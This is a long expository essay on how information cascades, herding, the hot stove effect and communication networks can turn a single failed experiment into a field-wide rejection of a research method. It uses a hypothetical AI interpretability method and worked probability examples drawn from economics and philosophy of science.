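# How influential posts and information cascades turn single results into field-wide negative verdicts

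## How a single result becomes a verdict on a method

Researchers in every field get most of their opinions about which methods work second-hand, because nobody has time to test everything. This usually does little harm. When a method fails for several groups, others hear about it and spend their time elsewhere. But sometimes a method's bad reputation rests on a single experiment that one widely read post or paper made famous, and many people avoid the method though hardly any of them have tried it. Economists use the theory of information cascades to explain how this can happen among sensible people. Scholars who study citations have also found claims that were stated with more certainty each time they were repeated, although the evidence behind them had not changed.

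Several recent disputes of this kind come from AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model by reading its internal activity, altering that activity, or reverse-engineering the computation. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check.

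### From the paper to the hallway

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tests method M, a tool that reads a language model's internal activity and flags false answers. In March 2025, the team builds its own version of M and tests it with trivia questions on a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters. As a baseline, it compares M with a linear classifier, one of the simplest statistical tools. M catches 71 of every 100 false answers, and the classifier catches 78. The team reports this honestly, but a year later a student new to the field hears that M doesn't work.

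| Where the claim appears | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "In March 2025 our implementation of M, on a 7-billion-parameter model, caught fewer false trivia answers than a linear classifier." | Nothing |
| Title | "M catches fewer false answers than a linear classifier" | Date, implementation, model size |
| Summary post | "A linear classifier beats M" | Task |
| Talk | "M doesn't beat simple baselines" | Which baseline: one comparison has become a whole class |
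| Hallway remark | "People tried M and it didn't work" | The baseline altogether, and the fact that one team did the trying |
| Advice to a student | "M doesn't work, pick something else" | The past tense: a failed attempt now sounds like a permanent fact about M |

Nobody in the table lied; each person passed on roughly what they had heard and shortened it a little. Yet the last wording is wrong even about the original experiment. The team never found that M was useless, only that it did worse than something else, and M still caught 71 false answers out of 100.

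Each omitted qualification was also a possible reason M lost. A bug or a badly chosen setting could make this version of M fail without showing that the idea is wrong. M might need a larger model. Trivia might suit linear classifiers, or the team might have tuned its classifier more carefully than M. The models of 2026 also differ from those of early 2025. A student who hears only the version in the last row cannot raise any of these objections.

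A *result* is what one study found about one method, in one implementation, on one task, against one comparison. A *negative verdict* is the general judgment that a method does not work or is not worth pursuing. A checklist for authors in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes much the same distinction for claims about models. Reporting that one model behaved in a certain way at one time involves no general claim, but expecting the behaviour to recur or crediting the model with a capacity or trait does.

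Science would be useless if nobody generalised, so moving from a result to a verdict is not in itself a mistake. If M's own inventors had tuned it for months and it had still failed on even the easiest task, the student would be wise to pick another method. But the last row of the table would look the same whether or not M had been tested that thoroughly.

The available measurements of how often qualifications are dropped mostly concern related kinds of claim, such as what AI systems can do or what a medical trial found. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts frame their conclusions in terms of "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Only 18.4% of the full texts state when the test took place. The original papers therefore often omit the date or generalize beyond the models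 tested, before anyone else repeats the result. The study did not rerun any of the tests, and some of the broad conclusions may also be true of newer models.

Papers that cite a result can leave out which systems it covered. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives an example from a 2017 experiment, in which Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading-comprehension test to mislead software but not human readers. The best system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39 on the harder altered set. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that set, yet Bowman found prominent papers from 2020 that cited the experiment as a finding about "current deep learning systems" without mentioning which systems Jia and Liang had tested. Bowman knew of no scores for the very latest models of the day, so brittleness may have persisted, but those papers still claimed more than the experiment could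 support.

The summary post is a riskier step than it used to be, because people now leave so much summarising to AI. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific and medical texts from ten language models. They checked whether the summaries turned a finding about a counted group into a statement about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. The invented student's advice, "M doesn't work, pick something else", does all three. For a set of medical articles, they also compared the AI summaries with summaries by human experts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, and the human ones did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies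 did not solve the problem. However, the Claude models in the test showed no significant broadening of abstracts, and all ten systems date from March 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

In the experiments reported in *Generics in science communication*, participants thought unqualified general statements applied more widely than past-tense versions, but they found the past-tense versions more credible.

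There is hardly any evidence for the last rows of the table, because nobody records hallway remarks. The best available evidence is testimony. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay by a mentor of newcomers to alignment research, urges people who repeat a claim to say where they got it. Otherwise, a listener who hears the claim from several colleagues may count one source several times. Naming the study also lets an informed listener reply that they know it and that its analysis is broken.

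### Why everyone might agree

Suppose that two years later, none of the fifty researchers who could be using M is using it. This could have several explanations, and how much a newcomer can learn from it depends on which one is true.

When researchers drop a method M one after another, the cause could be an *information cascade*, in which people act on what others did, whatever their own evidence shows, so their actions add no information. Imagine a doctoral student who has M working tolerably well on her own problem. That experience is her *private signal*, evidence that others do not see. She hears that two strong groups have dropped M, decides that they must know something she doesn't, and drops it too. Her decision may be quite reasonable. But the next student now counts three departures, and the third adds no evidence, because the first student would have dropped M whatever her experiments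 showed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define a cascade as a situation in which a person's best action no longer depends on their private signal. They stress that a long run of identical choices is not enough to establish one. As a possible real example, they mention surgical fashions, which rose and fell among doctors who relied on their colleagues' practice.

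Or perhaps all fifty read the paper closely, ran the code and came away unimpressed. In that case they agree because they examined the same good evidence (*shared evidence*), not because they copied one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call the financial version "spurious herding". For example, when interest rates rise, stocks become less attractive, and investors sell at the same time without having watched one another. An outside observer could easily mistake this for real herding.

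*Reputational herding* means agreeing with others in public because dissent would damage one's standing. A junior researcher may still believe in M but leave it out of a grant application, knowing that the reviewers think poorly of it. The idea goes back to *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers worried about their reputations can rationally copy other managers and ignore substantial information of their own. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, since they trust their own judgment more and can better survive being wrong. If that carries over to research, well-known researchers are the best placed to defend an unpopular method.

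Researchers can leave a method because of fashion alone, without forming any opinion of it. Something newer attracts money and excitement, and they go to work on that instead. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, going from deeply unfashionable to the hottest topic in AI almost overnight in 2022. A newcomer who finds the old field deserted may then assume that someone has shown it to be a dead end.

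These explanations imply different effects for a rebuttal. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, people in a cascade are close to indifferent between their options, so even a modest piece of public news can change their choice, whereas a preference or pressure for conformity tends to keep a practice in place. If everyone reads a good rebuttal and nothing changes, a cascade on its own is a poor explanation. If nobody reads it, the lack of response is little help in telling the explanations apart.

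Outsiders can't easily tell the explanations apart, and Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be impossible in market data. An analyst can try to subtract everyone's reaction to public news and see whether their trades still move together. Because trading records don't show motives, any remaining pattern could come from a cascade, worry about reputation or the way fund managers are paid.

### Four questions for a case history

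Researchers leave a fuller record than traders do, including papers, code, citations and arguments in comment threads. We can use that record to ask four questions about any method a field has given up on.

1. **Who saw the evidence itself?** Rerunning an experiment, reading the paper and reading a post about the paper are very different kinds of contact with it. For written claims an investigator can follow the citations back to where they end. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* did this for two familiar figures about food and water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, and counted the trails that ended in a document with no source for the claim or without the claim at all.

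2. **How many independent failures were there?** Ten papers that cite one experiment amount to one failure. Two laboratories that ran the same code on the same model amount to somewhat more than one, though a shared bug would fool both. Failures by separate teams, with separate implementations and on different tasks, are what justify a general verdict.

3. **Did work on the method stop?** People often grumble about a method and go on using it. If publications, teams and funding carried on, the verdict was weaker than it sounded. If they did stop, the lack of later successes proves little, since nobody was trying.

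4. **What did the rebuttals show?** A rebuttal is a later work that disputes a result or the verdict drawn from it, and the difference matters. One critic may find a mistake in the original experiment. Another may accept the experiment and show that M does well on a different task, which leaves the result standing and damages only the verdict. A rebuttal can also fail, and a verdict that has survived serious attempts to overturn it deserves more trust than one that nobody challenged.

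Many first-hand witnesses, several separate failures and weak rebuttals suggest that people agreed because they shared evidence, and in that case the field was right to move on. If few people examined a single failure and most of the field then abandoned the method, that looks more like a cascade. The verdict may still be correct, because "cascade" only describes how people came to agree.

### Why alignment research is exposed

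The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations. Ten of those organisations, with roughly 120 full-time equivalents in total, are classified under interpretability. These figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they exclude interpretability teams inside organisations classified under other headings, such as Google DeepMind. Even if the true figures are double, probably only a handful of groups have the skill and interest to retest any one method, so a long list of independent failures is unlikely.

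News of a result also spreads faster than formal review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who publish first, or only, on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference takes place. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) drew on every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter, as well as the preprints, to cover a single year of the field. Forum discussions are often detailed and quick, and a commenter can point out a flaw within hours, where a journal would take months. But readers who see a post on its first day and don't return to it will miss any later correction.

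Mentors can also pass a negative verdict on to newcomers, since a mentor who thinks M is hopeless is unlikely to suggest it as a first project. According to *Applying to MATS*, the training programme has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Fellows join a stream, which one or more mentors lead around a shared research agenda. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which is a large number of people for a field of some 600. Good mentors save students from wasting months on bad ideas, and a beginner has little choice but to trust somebody. But *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay by a mentor, describes newcomers who went round workshops asking established people what to work on. The mentor was uneasy that they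 were "downloading a consensus to defer to", and never found a way to make them see it.

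## Theory: how readers who follow each other stop adding evidence

A field can end up rejecting a good method even if everyone who follows the doctoral student in dropping M chooses as sensibly as she did. The best-known model of how this happens is in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Everyone in the model uses the evidence they have correctly, and nobody is lazy, dishonest or keen to fit in, yet quite often they all make the same mistake.

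### Ann, Bob and Carol

Suppose M is either good or bad, with even odds at the start. Researchers decide one at a time whether to adopt or reject it. Before deciding, each runs a small private test that gives the right answer with probability p, independently of the other tests. The examples here use p = 0.7. Each researcher can see earlier researchers' decisions but not their test results.

In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her test to go on. It comes out negative, so she rejects M, and anyone watching can infer her result. If Bob's test is also negative, he rejects M too. If it is positive, it exactly cancels Ann's, so the odds are even again and he tosses a coin.

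Carol sees two rejections, but her own test was positive. She knows that Ann's test was negative. Bob's probably was too, though he may have had a positive result and tossed the coin. If M is good, the probability of two rejections is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. If M is bad, it is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. So before Carol considers her own test, the chance that M is good is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. Her positive result raises it to 43%, which is still less than half, so she rejects M. She would also have rejected it after a negative result, so her test doesn't affect her decision.

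The fourth person can work this out, so he learns nothing from Carol's rejection. He is in the same position she was in, so he too rejects M whatever his own test shows, and so does everyone after him. The hundredth researcher sees 99 rejections, but they contain the evidence of at most two tests.

This also holds for values other than 0.7. After two rejections and a positive test of her own, Carol's odds that M is good are (2 − p) to (1 + p), which are below even whenever p is above one half. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their tests would have cancelled out. Carol would then have followed her own test, as Ann did, and the process would have started again from her.

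### How often everyone is wrong

Now suppose that M really is good. The first two people both reject it with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and both take it up with probability p(1 + p)/2. Otherwise they split, and the next two people start again from even odds. Since a split only postpones the outcome, the chance of ending in the wrong cascade depends on the first two probabilities alone:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [(1 − p)(2 − p) + p(1 + p)]

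At p = 0.7 this is 0.39 / 1.58, or about 25%. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun is 21% after two people, about 4% after four, and well under 0.1% after ten.

The table compares this with two alternatives: relying on one test, and putting 21 tests on the table and going with the majority.

| Accuracy of each test | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | The majority of 21 tests is wrong |
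|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |

A field of several hundred people who watch one another's decisions does only slightly better than one person working alone. If they pooled enough test results instead, their error would shrink towards zero. When each person's test is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), watching decisions gives about 18% of the improvement that unlimited pooling would, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this share stays below half however accurate the tests are.

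The order of the test results matters a great deal. If the first four are positive, positive, negative, negative, everyone adopts M. The same four results in reverse order lead everyone to reject it.

The 1992 paper uses its own submission to a journal as an example. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper has reason to think a little less of it. A third referee, who hears of two rejections, has reason to be more doubtful. Only rejections can accumulate this way, because the first acceptance ends the process.

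In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same conclusion. In his opening example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine people have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A happens to choose first. The second person's information cancels the first person's, so she goes by general opinion and picks A. The third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, so all 100 end up in A.

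In Banerjee's model, people choose in turn from a line of options, only one of which pays. Some have no information, and those who have some may have been misled. The setup is closer to choosing a research direction than to judging a single method, and Banerjee mentions academics who pick a topic because it is "hot". However large the population, there is a fixed chance that nobody ever finds the right option. If people ignored one another, somebody in a large enough population would be bound to find it. Banerjee calls the harm that each follower does to those who choose later a "herd externality". People who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

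### One influential post

A single source can have the same effect as Ann and Bob if everybody in the field reads it and trusts it more than their own small tests. Suppose a well-known group publishes a negative result about M, and such results are right 85% of the time. Each reader still has a private test that is right 70% of the time.

After reading the post, everyone puts the chance that M is good at 15%. A reader whose own test was positive multiplies odds of 15 to 85 by 7 to 3 and arrives at 29%. She drops M, and so do later readers who each get a positive test. Two positive tests would bring the chance to 49% and three to 69%, so three of these readers would keep M if they shared their results. But each of them has seen only one positive test, and people seldom write up a small result that they decided not to act on.

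If the post is wrong, about 35 of the first 50 readers will have an unpublished positive result, compared with about 15 if it is right. Anyone who could count these results would know almost for certain whether M was good. But all 50 readers have dropped M in both cases, so an outsider can't tell which is true.

Even so, following the post is reasonable in this example, since it leads the field astray 15% of the time, compared with 25% when readers have only one another's decisions to go by. The danger comes from sources that are only slightly more accurate than the readers' own tests. Readers whose tests are 70% accurate would all follow a post that is 71% accurate, and the whole field would then be wrong 29% of the time. With these numbers, seeing a post at the start helps readers as a group only if it is right at least 75% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues made the same point about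 public health in 1992, arguing that sketchy early announcements about the benefits of oat bran or fish oil may do more harm than good, whereas strong evidence about smoking probably helps everyone.

Readers also have to guess how accurate a source is, and they may go by its reputation. The 1992 paper notes that even physicists can carefully examine the evidence for only a few major theories, and it predicts that a theory's adoption will depend on the reputation of its early supporters. If readers believe a famous laboratory is right 85% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time on this kind of question, they will all follow it and be wrong 40% of the time. Some courts guard against this. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, so that the juniors committed themselves before they heard the most respected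 opinion.

### Passing on the conclusion without the reasons

So far people have learned from what others do. Researchers also talk, which ought to help. If Carol told the next person, "I'd put M at 43%", he could tell that her test had been positive even though she had rejected M, because a negative one would have left her at about 12%. When everyone truthfully reports a probability, no cascade forms.

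But people rarely talk like this. They say that a film is worth seeing or that a method doesn't work. If each person can report only "works" or "doesn't work", the model is the same as the original, with statements in place of decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the result a *belief cascade*, in which people's stated opinions no longer depend on their private evidence. Carol at 43% and a colleague at 2% both say "M doesn't work", and a listener cannot tell that Carol was nearly persuaded of the opposite.

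The survey suggests that scientific claims may spread in this way, because scholars often rely on later descriptions instead of the original papers, but it says that whether belief cascades occur in practice is an empirical question. As evidence it cites a 2009 study in which Greenberg traced unfounded medical claims through chains of citations. Greenberg wrote that citation can generate "information cascades", in a passage quoted in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of a type of lung surgery. This use of the term is looser, because Carol set aside a test result she had, while an author who copies a citation may never have had any evidence to set aside.

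In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy and colleagues traced citations for the claims that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the freshwater that people withdraw. About 80% of the citation trails for the first claim and about 60% for the second led to no supporting data. About 9% of the trails turned a hedged claim into a flat one, while about 8% made a firm claim sound less certain. The study's data cannot show whether any of the citing authors had private doubts, which a belief cascade in the strict sense would require.

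### What it takes to break a cascade

By the same arithmetic, modest public news can end even a very large cascade. After Ann and Bob's two rejections, the chance that M is good is 25%, and a thousand more rejections don't change it. Suppose someone then publishes a positive result that is only as accurate as a private test. The chance rises to 43%. A reader whose own test was positive reaches 64% and takes M up, while a reader whose test was negative returns to 25% and rejects it. Readers' decisions depend on their own evidence again, so others can learn from them.

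The published result could be even weaker than this. With p = 0.7, a result that is 57% accurate is enough to make a reader with a positive test change her mind, no matter how many people have already rejected M.

A cascade that began with a strong public post is somewhat harder to break. Against the post with an accuracy of 0.85, a public rebuttal needs an accuracy of about 0.71 before a reader whose own test was positive will act on that test. A rebuttal as accurate as the post cancels it, and everyone goes back to relying on their own tests. The accuracy a rebuttal needs therefore depends on the accuracy of the original result, however many people have repeated that result since.

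In the model, a good rebuttal should have a visible effect once people have read it, but it need not change the whole field's view at once. The first sign would be disagreement, as some researchers return to M and others stay away, each for their own reasons. One rebuttal can also set off a new cascade in the wrong direction, so repeated public evidence is safer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a group of 1,000 people would settle on the right answer if their private tests were 75% accurate. The group would do so 81% of the time without public results, 86% with an average of one public result along the way, and 98% with an average of ten.

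The economists give hybrid corn as a possible example of a lasting rejection that was eventually reversed. Iowa farmers interviewed for a 1943 study had waited nine years on average between hearing of the new seed and planting it, and the economists suggest that new evidence that the seed worked broke a cascade of rejection. The farmers may instead have been cautious, or short of money during the Depression.

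The fragility of cascades does little good if no shocks arrive to break them. The 2021 survey describes work by Daughety and Reinganum on American appeals courts, which can copy one another's mistakes for a long time. The Supreme Court could correct these mistakes, but it seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree. A research field has a similar problem if agreement about M discourages researchers from producing new evidence about it.

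The prediction also depends on readers understanding that most of the rejections were copies. Suppose a reader sees ten researchers reject M and takes each rejection for an independent test. He will put the odds against M at about 4,800 to 1. A rebuttal with an accuracy of 0.85 only lowers them to about 840 to 1, so he ignores it. The same rebuttal would raise the probability in M's favor from 25% to 65% for a reader who understands how the cascade arose. Bikhchandani and colleagues review several models with this kind of double-counting, in which a growing crowd becomes more certain and harder to persuade, even when it is wrong. So even if a strong rebuttal changes nothing, people may have been copying one another and mistaking the copies for evidence.

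### How well the assumptions fit research

The most obvious difference is that researchers publish evidence as well as decisions. Readers learn far more from a paper with data and code than Bob learns from Ann's bare rejection, and if everyone could see every test, the errors in the table would disappear with time. This is the strongest reason to doubt that research works like the model. But the evidence has to be fairly complete to correct the errors. In one version of the model in the survey, each person sees the previous person's test as well as everyone's decisions, and wrong cascades can still last for ever. Published papers leave out many of the small private tests that would show a verdict to be mistaken.

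Using evidence also takes effort. Suppose Bob's test takes him even a little effort to run. A positive result could only cancel Ann's rejection and leave him undecided, so the test cannot improve his choice, and he copies her instead. Everyone after him does the same, and the whole field then depends on Ann's single test, which is wrong 30% of the time. A similar thing happens when asking people about their reasons takes a little effort, because at some point it becomes easier to copy than to ask. Open publication therefore helps most when the evidence is easy to read and check, and much less when a serious check means repeating the work, which might take weeks for an experiment on M.

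Researchers can also hold opinions with different degrees of confidence, and they can give M a tenth of their time instead of all or none of it. If their choices reflect even small differences in belief, others can recover the evidence behind those choices and no cascade forms. But a few extra options may not be enough. In one of the survey's examples, people choose a position between 0 and 1 and lose more the further they are from the truth. When they can pick only 0 or 1, Ann's choice reveals her test result. If they can also pick the middle, then at p = 0.7 Ann does so whatever her test shows, because either extreme is too risky. Everyone after her does the same. In a research field, this might look like universal agreement that the question is still open. With five options instead of three, the typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

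A researcher who rejected M last year can try it again this year, but whether the group corrects itself depends on who pays attention to whom. In very large networks where each person watches only a limited number of others, and those others watch back directly or through a short chain, everyone eventually settles on the right choice. The survey uses the term "royal family" for a small group that everybody watches but that does not watch everybody else. If its members start with misleading evidence, they can lead the entire population to the wrong choice, even though everyone else's early decisions contained enough information to correct it. A few prominent laboratories could be such a group. Comments under their posts counteract this if the laboratories read them and say so when they change their minds.

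People with unusually strong evidence can also break a cascade. The simple model excludes them because it gives every test the same modest accuracy. If researchers sometimes get a result decisive enough to outweigh any number of rejections, the group eventually learns the truth, though this may take a very long time. Learning the truth is no longer guaranteed once each test has even a small fixed cost.

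Stubborn people can also give others new information, even without strong evidence. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that in laboratory versions of the game, participants who depart from the rational strategy often rely mainly on their own information, which reveals it to everyone who chooses after them. So a researcher who keeps working on M after the rest have left may help the field even if she is overconfident. But others can learn from her choice only if they realise she is relying on her own results.

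The model also assumes that everyone needs M to be more likely good than bad before trying it. That threshold is often too high in research, where a success can be worth many times the effort of trying. If a good M would be worth five times the effort, a 20% chance is enough. After the influential post, a reader with a positive test (29% chance that M is good) would then carry on and one with a negative test (7%) would stop, so others could again infer each reader's result from their choice. By this reasoning, cascades are a greater threat to modest improvements than to methods that would matter a great deal if they worked.

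Finally, M may be good for one researcher's problem and useless for another's. Someone who knows this should give less weight to other people's rejections, just as a vegetarian learns little from a meat-eater's choice of restaurant. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) expected cascades to start later, and less often, when the value of a choice varies from person to person. But when people shorten "M did worse on trivia questions" to "M doesn't work", the next researcher can't tell that those who rejected M had a different problem from hers, so she has no reason to discount their rejections.

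## Theory: why an abandoned method rarely gets a second test

A researcher can wrongly reject a good method without copying anybody. Suppose she tries M on her own problem, has bad luck and goes back to her usual tool. She then collects no more evidence about M, so she never learns that she was unlucky. If she had been lucky with a poor method instead, she would have kept using it in her ordinary work and would soon have noticed its failures. Somebody has to go back to a wrongly rejected method on purpose to discover that it is good.

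### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* retells the Mark Twain remark behind the name. A cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, but it won't jump on a cold one either.

Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat what succeeded become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against new options and risky ones. A new method has a short record, so one failure weighs heavily. A method with highly variable results is also more likely to start with a bad run than a steadier method that is equally good on average. People who avoid such methods could simply be learning from experience, even if they look timid or conservative.

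Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people don't abandon an option but only use it less because they think it inferior. A researcher who spends only a tenth of her time on M will still learn about it, but slowly, so a mistakenly low opinion of M lasts longer than an equally mistaken high one. Denrell also showed that even among learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most end up underestimating an option's value.

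The effect arises when people see only the outcomes of their own choices. A researcher who has dropped M could still discover the mistake from the results of colleagues who use it, but not if they have all dropped it too.

### Losing the better method two times in three

Statisticians study this kind of learning through *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each play used to learn about another machine could have gone to the one that already looks best.

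Suppose researchers know that the established method solves half the problems they try it on, but don't know that M would solve 60%. A researcher starts by treating every success rate for M from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). After s successes and f failures, her best estimate of M's success rate is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). This estimate is below one half exactly when failures outnumber successes, and she then goes back to the established method.

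Let x be the probability that she ever gives up. With probability 0.4 her first trial fails and she stops at once. With probability 0.6 it succeeds and M is one ahead. To give up from there, she has to see M lose that lead, which has probability x, and then fall behind, which again has probability x. So

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies when a method succeeds more often than it fails. She therefore has a two-in-three chance of abandoning the better method. Half of all researchers in her position would abandon it by the third trial.

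For a new method that succeeds only 40% of the time, the same reasoning gives x = 0.6 + 0.4x². The only solution that can be a probability is 1, so she always drops the worse method eventually, after five trials on average. Even if it began with five straight successes, she would drop it after about 30 more trials on average.

When she gives up, she has always recorded exactly one more failure than successes, whether the method is good or bad. Any such record is 1.5 times as likely if the method is bad as if it is good. A newcomer who started with even odds and read all her notes should therefore give M a 40% chance of being the better method.

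Several independent failures are much stronger evidence than one. If ten researchers each tested M independently, all ten would give up on it with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. If nine of them copied the first one's decision, the probability would be 67%.

### What happens when researchers share their results

Copying is an extreme case, and scientists usually share data as well as decisions. Suppose the ten researchers each try M once a month, pool their results, and all continue until failures outnumber successes. They now abandon M about 27% of the time, which is much better than the 67% for a typical researcher working alone. But when the pooled results look bad, all ten stop together, whereas at least one of ten isolated researchers would almost always continue.

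Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this problem with computer simulations. In an introductory example, four medical researchers give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. The two who favour it test it. The new treatment is better, but both experiments slightly favour the old one, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After all four hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher gives the new treatment only a 46% chance of being better, so nobody tests it again. If she had seen only her own result, she would still have given it a 56% chance and would have run another experiment.

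In the simulations, researchers are linked in a network, and each sees only their own results and those of their neighbours. They all use the method they think is better, and they learn nothing about the new method by using the old one. Zollman compared a ring, where each person has two neighbours, with a wheel, which adds links from one central person to everyone else, and a complete network, where everyone sees everything. When the new method was better, researchers in the ring were most likely to settle on it and those in the complete network least likely, though the complete network was much faster. When the old method was better, researchers in every network were certain to settle on it, and the links affected only how quickly they did so.

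The central person in the wheel resembles the influential source in the cascade models, but the complete network, where everyone was equally prominent, did worse. Among all possible networks of six people, the total number of links predicted failure, but inequality in the number of links did not. Breaking up a famous laboratory's audience would therefore not help if everybody still read everything. Sparse networks did better because a run of bad results reached only the people nearby, so somebody elsewhere kept using the new method.

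*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this benefit appears only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman had set the two methods' success rates at 0.5 and 0.501, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525.

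A larger community also has less need to limit communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, researchers in the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time, and those in the ring found it 100% of the time. Few communities would accept the ring's delay for that gain, since the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

Sparse communication helps most when there are few researchers, each batch of evidence is small and the methods are close in quality. The first two conditions seem realistic for interpretability. Only a handful of groups could retest a given method, and batches of evidence may be smaller than they look. One bug or bad setting can spoil every answer in a 1,000-question test, so the test may provide little more evidence than a single trial about M itself, as opposed to this version of it. The third condition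 is less certain. If M were far better than its rivals, a small community would probably notice despite some bad luck.

Rosenstock and colleagues preferred to have some researchers who are stubborn or who experiment with methods they don't favour, rather than have researchers hide results from one another, which would be a strange way to address a shortage of evidence. They also reviewed a related model in which people sometimes try the option that looks worse. Sparse networks perform better when people do this rarely, but the complete network performs better when they do it often. Sharing results is harmful mainly when everybody responds to them by doing the same thing.

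Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that slow-changing habits, communication errors and sparse networks can all help groups by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while before the group agrees on one. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) now limits this benefit to difficult problems and notes that the harm from the delay may outweigh it.

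### Researchers who know better and still don't test

In these simulations, everyone uses the method they believe is best. Real researchers may also want to do what their colleagues do. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, illustrate this with smallpox variolation, which meant deliberately giving someone a mild infection to make them immune. In the early 1700s, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had her son variolated in Turkey. Her physician, Charles Maitland, supervised the procedure and knew it worked, but back in England he was reluctant to perform it in front of other doctors.

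Weatherall and O'Connor gave each simulated researcher a reward for matching others. The value of using a method became

k × (neighbours using it − neighbours using the other) + its estimated success rate

where k measures how much conformity matters. Researchers still see their neighbours' data in full, so they have no need to guess at anyone's private evidence. The model is therefore closer to reputational herding than to an information cascade.

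When the two methods had success rates of 0.5 and 0.55 and researchers had almost no wish to conform (k = 0.0005), 96% of communities of ten ended up with everyone using the better method. With a stronger wish to conform (k = 0.1), only 55% did, little better than a coin toss. In some communities, everyone used the worse method even though some members correctly believed the other was better. Those members never tested it, so they never produced the data that might have persuaded the rest.

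The size of this drop depends heavily on the chosen numbers. At k = 0.1, a single extra neighbour on one side outweighs a difference of 0.2 in success rates, which is four times the real difference between the methods. Nobody has measured k for a research field, so the 55% does not predict how often real fields go wrong. The general pattern is more secure, because more conformity led to worse choices in almost all the settings Weatherall and O'Connor tried.

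Conformity does more damage when there are more methods to choose from. With k = 0.5, communities found the best method 34% of the time among three methods, 25% among four and 19% among five, about as often as random choice would. Without conformity, they still found the best of five more than 88% of the time. A community was more likely to come to believe the truth if its researchers sometimes ignored their colleagues and experimented according to their own beliefs, provided they did so often enough.

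### A model in which true claims usually survive

A well-known model in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict all this. It describes how a community comes to accept or reject a claim, such as "M works". Researchers test the claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs without allowing for the missing results. The process ends when the community believes the claim strongly enough to treat it as a fact, or doubts it enough to discard it.

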